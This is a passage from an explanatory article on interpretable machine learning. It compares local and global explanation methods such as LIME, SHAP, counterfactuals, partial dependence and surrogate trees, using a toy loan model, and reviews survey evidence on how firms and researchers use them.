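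The counterfactual request of −1 gives the applicant something specific to do, and anyone with access to the model can check it with one query. *Methods Overview* therefore considers counterfactuals better than LIME or SHAP for justifying decisions, since they report the model's actual predictions instead of building another model on top of it. But an applicant who hears only about the salaried job may not realise that a smaller loan would also have worked, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals.

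They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For white students, the program typically reported the exam score that would have produced an average prediction. For black students, it reported an exam score and also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the model's dependencies.

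The same experiment shows how much the choice of distance matters. With an ordinary unscaled distance and race restricted to the two values in the data, some counterfactuals required impossible earlier grades, such as −1.6. Scaling the distance fixed the impossible grades. Without the restriction on race, the program also produced fractional and negative values for it.

The method changes features independently, but an applicant who takes a salaried job may also have a new income. The lender may also replace its model before the applicant reapplies. For images, the same kind of search produces adversarial examples, in which barely visible changes make a network assign an image to a different class. Such an image is close to the original but may not resemble anything a camera would record, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals aren't yet reliable for images.

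### The answers side by side

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, kernel width 1 | Predictions | Often thousands of queries | Loan size −0.96, employment +1.73 |
| Shapley values | Predictions and data to average over | Grows exponentially unless sampled | Loan size −1, employment −1 |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | One backward pass | Loan size −1, employment +2 |
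| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Gradients and a baseline | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Loan size −1, employment −1 |
| Counterfactual | Predictions and a distance | A search | Ask for −1, or have a salaried job |

The −1 for loan size in this table is both a gradient and a Shapley value. The gradient is the change in the score for each extra unit of loan, while the Shapley value is the loan's share of the gap between the score and the average score. For the salaried applicant who asks for a loan of −2, the gradient is +1, because a larger loan would raise the score, but the Shapley value is −1, because the score is below average. An applicant who reads Shapley values as advice about which way to change a feature could therefore lower their score.

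### When the local approximation fails

Local linearity fails near sharp boundaries. Suppose someone explains the lender's decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, instead of the score. For a self-employed applicant, the decision is 1 for every loan below the average and 0 for every loan above it. The slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it doesn't exist. A narrow neighbourhood around a loan of size 2 contains only refusals, so a local model fitted there would show no effect of loan size. A model fitted to a neighbourhood wide enough to include approvals would show an effect, but its straight line would turn the sudden jump into a gradual slope.

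Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variants and showing users the result.

The neighbourhood can also be too wide. In the toy version of LIME, increasing the kernel width from 1 to 10 shrinks the weight on loan size from −0.96 to −0.02 and the weight on employment from 1.73 to 0.10. The linear model now gives the applicant a score of −0.14 instead of −2. At this width, salaried and self-employed applicants count almost equally, and the opposite effects of loan size cancel out. The loan model is the same in both cases, so an applicant could receive either explanation depending on a setting the lender chose.

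This isn't unique to the toy model. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derive a formula for the weights LIME produces on tabular data with very many samples, and the formula includes the algorithm's settings. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, considers the choice of neighbourhood especially critical for tabular data. The standard Python package sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features by default. This width does not depend on how quickly the model's predictions change near a particular applicant.

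Chance adds to the problem when LIME uses fewer samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the random sampling around the input as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. According to *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations*, a page in the documentation of the InterpretML software library, LIME's explanations are occasionally unstable and depend heavily on how the program creates variants of the input.

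Wachter and colleagues show that a local linear model can fail even on a function of one variable. They fitted straight lines around the same point over ranges of different widths, and some lines rose while others fell. They imagined a person who wanted a score of −10 or lower. The line that matched the function most closely at the starting point predicted that an input of −2.5 would achieve this, but the actual score there was 91.5. A counterfactual search found that an input of 2.15 would work.

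## Why are post-hoc explanations of whole models said to be of little help?

Global post-hoc methods try to describe a whole trained model instead of single predictions. The most common are partial dependence, accumulated local effects, permutation importance and global surrogates. Critics argue that these descriptions leave out too much, or are wrong too often, to be of much use. The toy loan model is a hard test because its two features affect the score only through their interaction.

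### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

*Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of Molnar's book, describes the partial dependence of a feature as the expected prediction after averaging over all the other features. An analyst can calculate it for loan size in three steps:

1. Give every applicant in the data the same loan size, such as 2, and leave their other features unchanged.
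2. Average the model's predictions.
3. Repeat this for other loan sizes and plot the averages as a curve.

With n cases, the height of the curve for feature j at the value v is

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of case i), summed over the cases

In the toy model, salaried applicants for a loan of size 2 score 2 and self-employed ones score −2, so the average is 0. The two groups also cancel out at every other loan size. If the analyst instead makes everyone salaried, the scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, which also average 0. Both curves are therefore flat at 0, although changing either feature can turn a refusal into an approval.

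The first step can also create cases that never occur, such as a flat of 30 square metres with seven rooms. **Accumulated local effects** avoid most of these. The method divides a feature's range into intervals. Using only the cases in each interval, it changes the feature from the interval's lower end to its upper end and averages the change in the prediction. The curve is the running total of these averages. In the toy model, raising the loan size from 1 to 2 raises the score of salaried applicants by 1 and lowers that of self-employed applicants by 1, so this curve is flat as well.

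The two methods give different results when features are correlated. Suppose that salaried applicants asked only for loans above the average and self-employed applicants only for loans below it. Partial dependence would still be flat, because it would average over salaried applicants with small loans even though there are none. The accumulated curve would match the changes in score for real applicants, falling by 1 between −2 and −1, where everyone is self-employed, and rising by 1 between 1 and 2, where everyone is salaried.

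### Permutation importance

Permutation importance shows that both features matter, even though their curves are flat. It measures how much worse the predictions become after an analyst shuffles one feature. If the toy model's scores match the true outcomes exactly, its error is zero before the shuffling. Shuffling employment gives half the applicants the wrong status, which changes their score from s to −s and produces a squared error of 4s². The average of s² is 2.5, so the average error is 10 for these applicants and 0 for the rest, or 5 overall. Shuffling loan size also adds 5. For comparison, a model that gave everyone a score of 0 would have an error of 2.5.

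Permutation importance thus shows that both features matter a great deal, but not the direction of their effects or how they combine. The additive model x₁ + 1.58x₂ has almost exactly the same importances, although its features don't interact. Other rankings, such as mean absolute Shapley values, also give each feature a single number.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one everywhere. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, which uses car insurance pricing as its example, describes three steps:

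1. Train the black box.
2. Choose a dataset and record the black box's predictions for it.
3. Train an interpretable model to reproduce those predictions.

Analysts often measure the imitation by R², the share of the variance in the black box's predictions that the surrogate g reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(g − f)² / Σ(f − average of f)²

For the toy model, the best linear surrogate by squared error has a slope of zero for both features and predicts 0 for everyone, because salaried and self-employed applicants again cancel out. Its squared errors and the squared deviations of the model's outputs from their mean both sum to 20 across the eight kinds of applicant, so R² is 0. The surrogate is useless, but the analyst can see this from its R², whereas a flat partial dependence curve comes with no such number.

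The four-leaf decision tree described earlier, which splits by employment and then by loan size, does much better. It reproduces all eight decisions, though not the exact scores.

TREPAN, an early method for extracting trees from neural networks, uses the network to create extra training data. As Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe it, the algorithm works like this:

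1. Label the training cases with the network's predictions instead of the true outcomes.
2. Pick the leaf where a split could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. This is the leaf with the highest value of (share of cases that reach it) × (1 − agreement there).
3. If few training cases reach that leaf, invent more that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it, and query the network for their labels.
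4. Choose a split. It can test one feature or require at least m out of n conditions, such as two out of three symptoms.
5. Stop splitting a leaf once nearly all its cases belong to one class, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

Ordinary algorithms run short of data near the bottom of a tree. TREPAN doesn't, because it can query the network as often as it needs to. Craven and Shavlik considered at least 1,000 cases for each split and allowed at most 15 splits. They tested the method on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data:

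| Dataset | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of extracted tree | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Extracted tree agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were also smaller. On the protein-coding data, they averaged 10 splits, against 155 for C4.5. These are good results, but the networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik also measured comprehensibility only by tree size, without testing whether people understood the trees.

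### Nobody can hold a whole model in mind

The argument against these methods combines claims from several authors. People can't grasp a whole model, so they need a summary. But a summary that averages hides interactions, and one that imitates the model is wrong somewhere unless it is as complicated as the model. An imitation that was never wrong could replace the model. The person affected by a decision also wants to know about that decision rather than the model in general.

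*Scope of Interpretability* argues that a model with more than a handful of parameters probably won't fit in a person's short-term memory. Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two.

Limited human memory is a weak objection to global explanations, although people can't hold a large model in mind all at once. A partial dependence curve covers one feature, and a reader can follow a tree of 15 splits on paper, one path at a time. People also learn a lot from parts of a model, as the asthma curve in the pneumonia model showed. Limited memory is the reason for summarising models, and LIME limits the number of parts in an explanation for the same reason, so limited memory doesn't favour local methods over global ones.

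Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that a summary can be useful even if it is extremely simple. Scientists learn from toy models such as the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe predators and prey with a few terms and leave out almost everything else about an ecosystem. Short rule lists and sparse trees could similarly show non-experts which features matter most in an opaque model and what effect they have. This works only if the features mean something to people, which excludes models that take raw pixels.

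Páez also points out that a toy model in science describes the same part of the world as a detailed one, while a surrogate describes another model. That seems to make a surrogate easier to check, because an analyst can compare it with its target on as many inputs as necessary. The check matters because a simple surrogate may not match its target. For example, the linear surrogate of the loan model explains none of the variance.

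### Averages hide interactions

The toy model's flat curves are an extreme case of this problem, which also arises with real data. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a page in the documentation of the popular software library scikit-learn, warns that an average can obscure different relationships within the data. In its example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the weather and other features. The page plots a separate temperature line for each case, and some of these lines are flat while others change above 35 degrees Celsius.

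Global methods can reveal interactions too:

- Separate lines for each applicant in the toy model form an X. The lines for salaried applicants rise from −2 to 2 as the loan grows, and those for self-employed applicants fall from 2 to −2.
- Partial dependence within each employment group gives the same two lines.
- The H-statistic measures how much of the joint effect of two features their separate curves miss. In the toy model it takes its maximum value, 1, because the separate curves miss everything.
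- The tree with two levels of splits reproduces every decision.

That tree is harder to find than to read because greedy algorithms, as described earlier, find no useful first split. TREPAN also starts with the best test of a single feature, but it should be able to get past this point because it doesn't stop when no split helps, and next tries adding conditions to the test. For example, the test "salaried or above-average loan" separates self-employed applicants with small loans, all of whom the model approves, from the rest, two thirds of whom it refuses.

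Interactions among more features are harder to identify. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to examine. If the loan score were also multiplied by a third feature, as in the earlier example, even the partial dependence of every pair would be flat. The individual lines would still rise for some applicants and fall for others, but finding out why would take further work. An analyst can at least detect that something is missing by comparing the partial dependence curves with permutation importance. A feature with a flat curve and high permutation importance must act through interactions or have effects that cancel out in some other way.

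The objection is therefore sound against a single average curve, but it doesn't apply to global explanations in general.

### A short imitation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this claim using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation g has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model f, the two must differ on at least one input, because if they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same complexity.

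The theorem concerns the function a model computes, not the model's size. If a network with a million weights multiplied loan size by employment exactly, the formula x₁ · x₂ would be a short and perfectly faithful explanation. The theorem also doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, which could be in one case in a billion or in every second case.

How closely a small tree can imitate a model depends on what the model has learned. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study trees that imitate yes-or-no decisions using only tests from some simple family. They prove that there are just three possibilities:

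- Trees of this kind can't approximate the decisions to every desired accuracy.
- They can, but no general limit exists on how deep the tree must be for a given accuracy.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution of cases.

Suppose a model approves applicants who fall inside a circle on a chart of two features. If the tests can use only one of the features, the trees fail. If the tests can be any straight line on the chart, trees can match the model as closely as anyone likes, but they may need more and more splits as applicants cluster near the edge of the circle. If no applicants fall within a thin ring around the circle, a polygon with a fixed number of sides separates the two groups perfectly. The toy model's decisions also belong to the third type, with a depth of two. A tree of fixed depth can still be too large for people to read, so this result doesn't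 guarantee a usable explanation.

Rudin also gives an example of an imitation that may be wrong about a model's reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, except through features that correlate with it. She suggests that calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations would be less misleading. Those names would also suit partial dependence and permutation importance, which don't imitate the model and so aren't wrong in the way a surrogate is. The toy model's flat curves, for example, correctly show its average scores.

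Rao also shows that the best local surrogate of a given complexity can't have a larger worst-case error than the best global one, because a global surrogate can also be used near any single input. In the toy model, no linear surrogate for the whole model can keep its largest error below 2, but the line −x₁ is exact for every self-employed applicant. However, Maratea and Ferone (2021) point out in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models* that a very simple model might fit a very complex one only in regions that shrink to a single point.

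For large generative models, Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things can't all be true: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They use length to stand in for interpretability, since people can't read and remember an explanation that is too long. Apart from small terms, their inequality is

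log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct outputs

The first and last terms are averages. Perplexity is low when the AI gives a high probability to the correct outputs, and the complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. The inequality holds roughly because a completely faithful explanation would allow someone to compress the correct output. The explanation and the compressed output together would describe that output, so their combined length can't be less than its complexity.

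This bound barely constrains explanations of a lender's model, because a yes-or-no decision takes only one bit to describe. It matters for systems that produce long texts or images. Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 50,000 bits and the log perplexity is 20,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must then be at least about 30,000 bits long, or several hundred words of ordinary text. Because short explanations are imperfect, Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the behaviour that matters for an application, that surrogates are a legitimate way to explain AI, and that regulators should assume explanations are never completely faithful.

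### A perfect imitation could replace the model

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, the owner could use the explanation instead, and the original model would already have been interpretable. By this argument, a surrogate is either unfaithful to the original model or makes it redundant.

A developer might welcome an extracted tree that made the network redundant. On the heart disease data, the tree TREPAN extracted was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the one C4.5 learned directly. A hospital could train the network, extract the tree and then use only the tree. The network would still have been worth training, because the extraction algorithm learned from it. But extracted models aren't always more accurate than directly learned ones, as the earlier comparison of JRip with GLocalX showed.

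The hospital might also keep the network, which was 2.7 points more accurate than the extracted tree, and use the tree as an overview of what the network usually does. Rudin would object that the hospital can't tell which of the tree's answers are wrong, but it can check any patient whose data it has by running both models and comparing their predictions. The tree can't explain a prediction that differs from its own, and even when the predictions match, the two models may have reached them in different ways.

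An auditor can't replace a lender's model, however good the imitation is. If two splits reproduce every decision, the auditor learns exactly which applicants the model refuses, even though the model may be more complicated than it needs to be. Even then, the lender might have a reason to keep the original, because the two-level tree gives the toy model's decisions but not its scores, which the lender might use to set interest rates.

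The redundancy argument also doesn't apply to partial dependence or permutation importance, because neither produces predictions that could replace the model's. It doesn't apply to local post-hoc explanations either, because an explanation that holds only near one applicant can't replace a model for everyone. But that doesn't make it an argument for using local explanations such as LIME. Rudin concludes that organisations should build interpretable models.

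### The person affected asks about one decision

A rejected applicant who sees the flat curve for loan size might conclude that asking for less wouldn't help. For a self-employed applicant in the toy model, this is false, because asking for a below-average loan would be enough for approval. A global average, even a correct one, doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

Some people have questions that go beyond single predictions. The *Model Interpretation* chapter of mlr3book, a guide to machine-learning software, lists four purposes of interpretation: gaining insight into the model as a whole, fixing flaws in the model or its data, understanding individual predictions, and checking whether the model harms particular groups or individuals. Only the third is purely about single predictions. *Global Model-Agnostic Methods* recommends global methods especially for debugging and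 for understanding general mechanisms in the data. Luo and colleagues surveyed only local methods, but they advise anyone who wants to understand how a model works to use global ones. They add that nobody could explain every judgement a self-driving car might make, but that explaining certain situations is feasible.

The flat curve for employment may be exactly what an auditor needs, because it shows that making everyone salaried would leave the average score unchanged. The only mistake would be to conclude that the model ignores employment, and the permutation importance of 5 shows that it does not.

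Applicants can also have an interest in how the model works as a whole. Páez notes that Article 13 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A short surrogate could help meet that duty, but readers would need to know that it is an approximation.

Two of the claims are therefore right in a narrower form. A surrogate much simpler than the function it imitates is wrong for some inputs, and a person affected by a decision needs reasons that hold for that decision. Together they are a good argument against using global surrogates to justify individual refusals, but not against using them in audits. An auditor looking for discrimination should, however, measure the surrogate's agreement with the model separately for each group. If a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 95% of applicants,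 and all the disagreements fall within a minority that makes up 10% of applicants, the surrogate is wrong about half of that minority.

### Are global explanations harder to compute?

Computation is rarely an obstacle to explaining a whole model with the standard global methods. For example, a partial dependence curve with 20 points and 1,000 applicants needs 20,000 predictions. For explanations that come with a guarantee, it is harder to say whether explaining a whole model takes more computation than explaining one prediction.

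*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies sets of features that are sufficient for a decision. A set is locally sufficient for one case if the decision in that case stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this is true for every case. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy and approves everyone else only if they have a high income. For an applicant with a past bankruptcy, that one feature is sufficient, but a globally sufficient set must also include income.

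The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Problems with the other labels have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and the Σ₂ᴾ-complete ones are probably the hardest.

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
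| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

In a linear model, the weights and one applicant's values show how much each feature contributes to the decision, so an algorithm can quickly pick the features that explain it. To explain the decisions for all applicants with one set of features, the algorithm has to check that no two applicants have the same values for those features but get different decisions, and there may be a vast number of pairs to check.

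Trees and neural networks reverse the order because they have only one minimal set of globally sufficient features, which contains every feature that can change the decision for at least one input. A program can find this set by testing the features one at a time, in any order. For a single input, there can be exponentially many minimal sets, and the program has to search for the smallest.

Whether local or global explanations are easier to compute also depends on the question. For a neural network, checking whether a feature belongs to every sufficient set takes polynomial time for one input, but the global version of the problem is coNP-complete. Calculating how often a decision stays the same when some features are fixed is equally hard locally and globally for all three types of model.

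The global sets can be easy to find but of little use. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the strict definition excludes a feature only if it never affects the decision, so the explanation often includes nearly every feature. They relax the definition by requiring only that the chosen features determine the decision with a certain average probability.

This version has the advantage that an extra feature can't make it worse on average over all applicants, whereas it can make a local explanation worse. Suppose a different lender refuses only self-employed applicants who ask for large loans, and that this describes a quarter of applicants. A salaried applicant asks for a large loan and is approved. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant would give the approval a probability of 75%. Learning that the loan is large lowers this to 50%, and learning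 that the applicant is salaried raises it to 100%. Averaged over all applicants, the probability given to the lender's actual decision rises from 62.5% with no features to 75% with loan size and 100% with both.

A program can therefore start with all the features and keep removing the one that matters least until any further removal would push the average below the required level. The remaining set is not necessarily the smallest possible. If the program averages over a fixed dataset, this procedure takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including a neural network. The equivalent task for a single prediction has no polynomial-time algorithm for neural networks unless P = NP.

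Even so, the answer is only a list of features. For the toy model, any required probability above 50% gives the set "loan size and employment", which is no more informative than the two permutation importances. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) defines a global sufficient reason as a condition that guarantees a particular outcome. In the toy model, for example, being self-employed with an above-average loan guarantees refusal. An auditor would learn much more from such a condition, but according to the paper, nobody has yet systematically studied how hard these conditions are to compute.

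## How far do local explanations dominate practice, and what drives it?

Local explanations are common in literature reviews, a survey of firms and interviews with practitioners, but global rankings of features are also common in the reviews and the survey. Several authors nevertheless treat the dominance of local explanations as settled. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) calls them the most common way to explain deep neural networks, though it gives no count, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes them as the kind that organisations deploy more often.

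The popularity of SHAP makes it hard to count local and global explanations separately. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that SHAP is often the first technique practitioners try on a black box, and classifies it as local. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) calls it one of the most widely used methods for global explanations. Both descriptions are correct because, as *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes, analysts can read SHAP's results for one case or aggregate them over a dataset. In the toy loan model, the refused applicant's Shapley values, −1 for each feature, are a local explanation. Averaging the absolute values over all eight kinds of applicant gives 0.75 for each feature, and a bar chart of these averages is a global explanation. If a survey records only that a firm uses SHAP, readers can't tell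 which kind its analysts look at.

### What researchers publish

Most recent reviews record which methods researchers used but not whether the explanations were local or global. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, recorded both for 61 studies of models that analyse dental images. Of these studies, 49 (80%) gave only local explanations, two gave only global ones, nine gave both, and one was unclear. More than half used Grad-CAM.

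Local explanations suit images because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a molar in one X-ray and empty background in the next, so averaging its importance over many X-rays is useless. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, engineers at one company working on software that detects drivers' facial expressions could examine the heat maps for one video, but they found no useful way to combine heat maps across 100 million frames.

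A column in a table of patient records, such as age, means the same thing in every row, so it makes sense to rank such features for the whole model. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that 61 of 121 studies used an explanation method, and 45 of those 61 ranked features by importance. Only nine used SHAP and one used LIME. Since importance rankings normally describe a model's overall behaviour, about three quarters of the studies that used an explanation method relied on a global one.

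SHAP is the most common method in three other reviews of health research: *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* and *Explainable AI in healthcare*. The table compares their counts with those for palliative care. One study can use several methods.

| Review | Studies or models with explanations | SHAP | LIME | Other common method |
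|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 61 studies | 9 | 1 | Feature importance rankings, 45 |
| *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* | 47 black-box models | 27 | Not given | Permutation importance, 7 |
| *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* | 22 studies | 21 | 1 | None |
| *Explainable AI in healthcare* | 36 studies | About 21 | About 11 | Grad-CAM, about 12 |

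The researchers in the 22 lifestyle studies mostly presented their SHAP values as bar charts or beeswarm plots, which rank features by their overall importance. A beeswarm plot still includes the single predictions, with a dot for every person in the data, but readers use it to see which features matter overall. If SHAP and LIME are counted as local, all 22 studies used local explanations, seemingly the most one-sided count in favour of local methods, but that count largely consists of global explanations that researchers built from local ones.

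The evidence for local dominance is also weak where researchers use readable models. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023) covered 24 studies, many of which predicted which code contains defects. Most of the explanations were internals of self-explaining models, such as coefficients. LIME was among the most common separate methods, but the studies mainly used classic machine learning, which often doesn't need a separate method.

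In some fields, most studies don't use any explanation method. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in only 40 of 213 studies (19%). About a third of the lifestyle studies and half of the palliative care studies used one. Local methods may therefore dominate a field's explanations even when most of its papers contain none.

### What firms run

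Published studies are a poor guide to how organisations use models day to day. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, provides more direct evidence. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% were using AI. Of those, 81% used some kind of explainability method, and more than half of firms used three or more. The most popular methods were feature importance, at 72%, and Shapley values, at 64%.

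The regulators describe feature importance as a general ranking of features, so the most common method is a global one. But the gap between the two methods is only eight percentage points, or about seven firms if both percentages refer to the firms that use AI. On the same assumption, at least 55% of these firms use both methods (72 + 64 − 81). The survey is therefore better evidence that firms combine methods than that either local or global explanations dominate.

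The survey also counts firms rather than explanations, so the published figures don't show how often firms use each method. A lender that produces Shapley values for every refused applicant counts once, as does an asset manager that drew a single SHAP chart while building a model. If lenders explain thousands of decisions a year but rank a model's features only when they update it, most of their explanations are local, even if every firm uses both methods.

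The financial sector has changed since then. The regulators published a fourth survey on 26 October 2026, with answers from 196 firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the firms were using AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses, and the most common model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. These percentages are not strictly comparable because the surveys differ in their respondents and categories. A ranking of features suits a model with 30 named inputs much better than a coding assistant, so the 2024 figures on explanation methods may no longer describe the typical system in a British bank.

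Bhatt and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that local explanations dominate practice. They interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations, and none of them reported deploying a global method, although some had studied such methods in research. Feature importance was by far the most popular technique, and Shapley values were its most common form.

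These results have two weaknesses as evidence about scope. First, the researchers focused on local techniques because they considered these more relevant to the people affected by a model, so their interviews may have missed global ones. Second, most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and about half were academic or non-profit bodies, so they may use explanations differently from an ordinary insurer.

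The conflict with the British survey may partly reflect different definitions of feature importance. Bhatt and colleagues define it as a set of scores for one input, while the Bank of England describes it as a general ranking. Also, an analyst who ranked features while developing a model, and never showed the ranking to anyone else, might tick "feature importance" in a survey but not say the organisation had deployed it.

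The data scientists without explanation tools mostly wanted help with questions about the model as a whole. They hoped to find groups of inputs on which it performed badly and to drop features it didn't need. One suspected that 5 features might work as well as 60. Others wanted to know whether a feature that had drifted since training mattered to the model. Local explanations can help answer these questions, but a data scientist who examines one prediction at a time won't learn which features the model can do without.

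### What affected people receive

Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly went to the engineers and data scientists who built the models. They list eight examples of local explanations in use, and none of these explanations went to the person the model had assessed. The readers were machine-learning engineers, including quality-assurance staff, in five examples, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three.

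One organisation in the study explained credit-risk models for banks. Before a model went into use, the banks' risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to check that the model relied on the features a human would use. Loan officers could also see the values, and customer support staff could use them when an applicant asked about a decision. The values could be turned into a sentence, such as one attributing 55% of the decision to age. Applicants did not yet see these explanations, although the organisation hoped to change that.

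An insurer tried to explain premiums by showing each customer which past drivers in the training data had most influenced the prediction. The calculation was too slow. Even when the insurer let it finish, it often picked out the same few unusual drivers for everyone, which gave a customer no information about people with a similar record.

Other organisations withheld explanations because they didn't match what experts in the field believed, or because the detail might help an outsider reconstruct private data. Some had a human expert check every explanation before users saw it. An explanation that reveals a spurious correlation is useful to an engineer, who can correct the model, but a company has little reason to send it to a customer.

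These interviews took place in 2019 or earlier. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions are now experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values or policy rules into ordinary sentences. These sentences are again meant for employees, such as call-centre staff and compliance officers, although a customer may hear them over the phone. The paper warns that they may be plausible without being faithful to the model being explained. Even if the SHAP values are faithful, the language model could add a reason that they don't support.

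Borrowers refused credit in the United States are the clearest exception, because lenders have to send them reasons. Lenders did so long before SHAP existed, usually with scorecards. The practice shows that affected people can routinely receive local explanations, but not that post-hoc methods produced them.

### Why local methods spread

**They work on existing models.** The organisation that explained credit-risk models let the banks' data scientists train a model to the accuracy they wanted, then calculated Shapley values without changing it. This matters even more to firms that buy their models. DIGIT reports that in the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. A bank can't turn a supplier's model into a scorecard, but it can run LIME or Kernel SHAP if it can submit cases and see the results.

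This explains well why post-hoc methods are more common than interpretable models, but not why they would be local. Partial dependence also needs only predictions, and permutation importance needs only predictions and the true outcomes, so a bank could apply either to the supplier's model just as easily.

**Software is already available.** Belle and Papantonis (2021), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, observe that data scientists often don't know the newer research methods, or struggle to tell them apart, and so use industry standards such as SHAP. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports that by February 2024, the Python package for SHAP had 193 million downloads, against 1.5 million for dice-ml, a package for counterfactual explanations. These figures don't count users, since automated systems account for some downloads and one person can download a package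 many times. But those factors alone probably don't explain a ratio of more than 100 to 1.

SHAP also suits the models that firms use most. A version called Tree SHAP calculates the values efficiently for combinations of decision trees, such as those built by gradient boosting. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses in the 2024 survey, more than three times the share of any other type of model. In research, the review of surgical infections found that the most common combination was SHAP with an ensemble (a model that combines several simpler ones), which accounted for 18 of the 47 explained black boxes.

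Convenience helps explain why SHAP is more popular than other local methods. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations liked counterfactual explanations because customers understood them easily, but had trouble generating changes that were possible in real life. LIME was easy to run, but the credit-risk organisation found that it gave explanations that didn't match human intuition. This may have been a poor reason to reject LIME, since an unintuitive explanation can still describe the model correctly, but practitioners acted on it.

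The SHAP package draws both local and global charts, so ready-made software doesn't favour local explanations over global ones. *The explanation dialogues*, a study of what experts expect from explanations under European data protection law, presented global and local SHAP as separate explanations. The global chart was meant for "how?" questions and the local charts for "why?" questions.

**The user's question concerns one case.** This is the only cause so far that favours local over global methods. A dentist looks at one patient's X-ray, and a support worker answers one customer's complaint. Data scientists at one company told Bhatt and colleagues that they needed explanations for such complaints, and another company had to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) cites research in which users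 often found local explanations more intuitive because these related to personal outcomes. It recommends global explanations for developers who debug or audit a model.

Bhatt and colleagues found that developers were the main readers of local explanations, which does not fit that division of labour neatly. Debugging also often begins with a single case. An engineer who sees that the software has wrongly detected a smile wants to know which part of that video caused the mistake. The company that analysed drivers' faces discovered that a model for detecting raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers needed a few heat maps to suspect the fault, but they would need many more to know how often it occurred.

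### What the law requires

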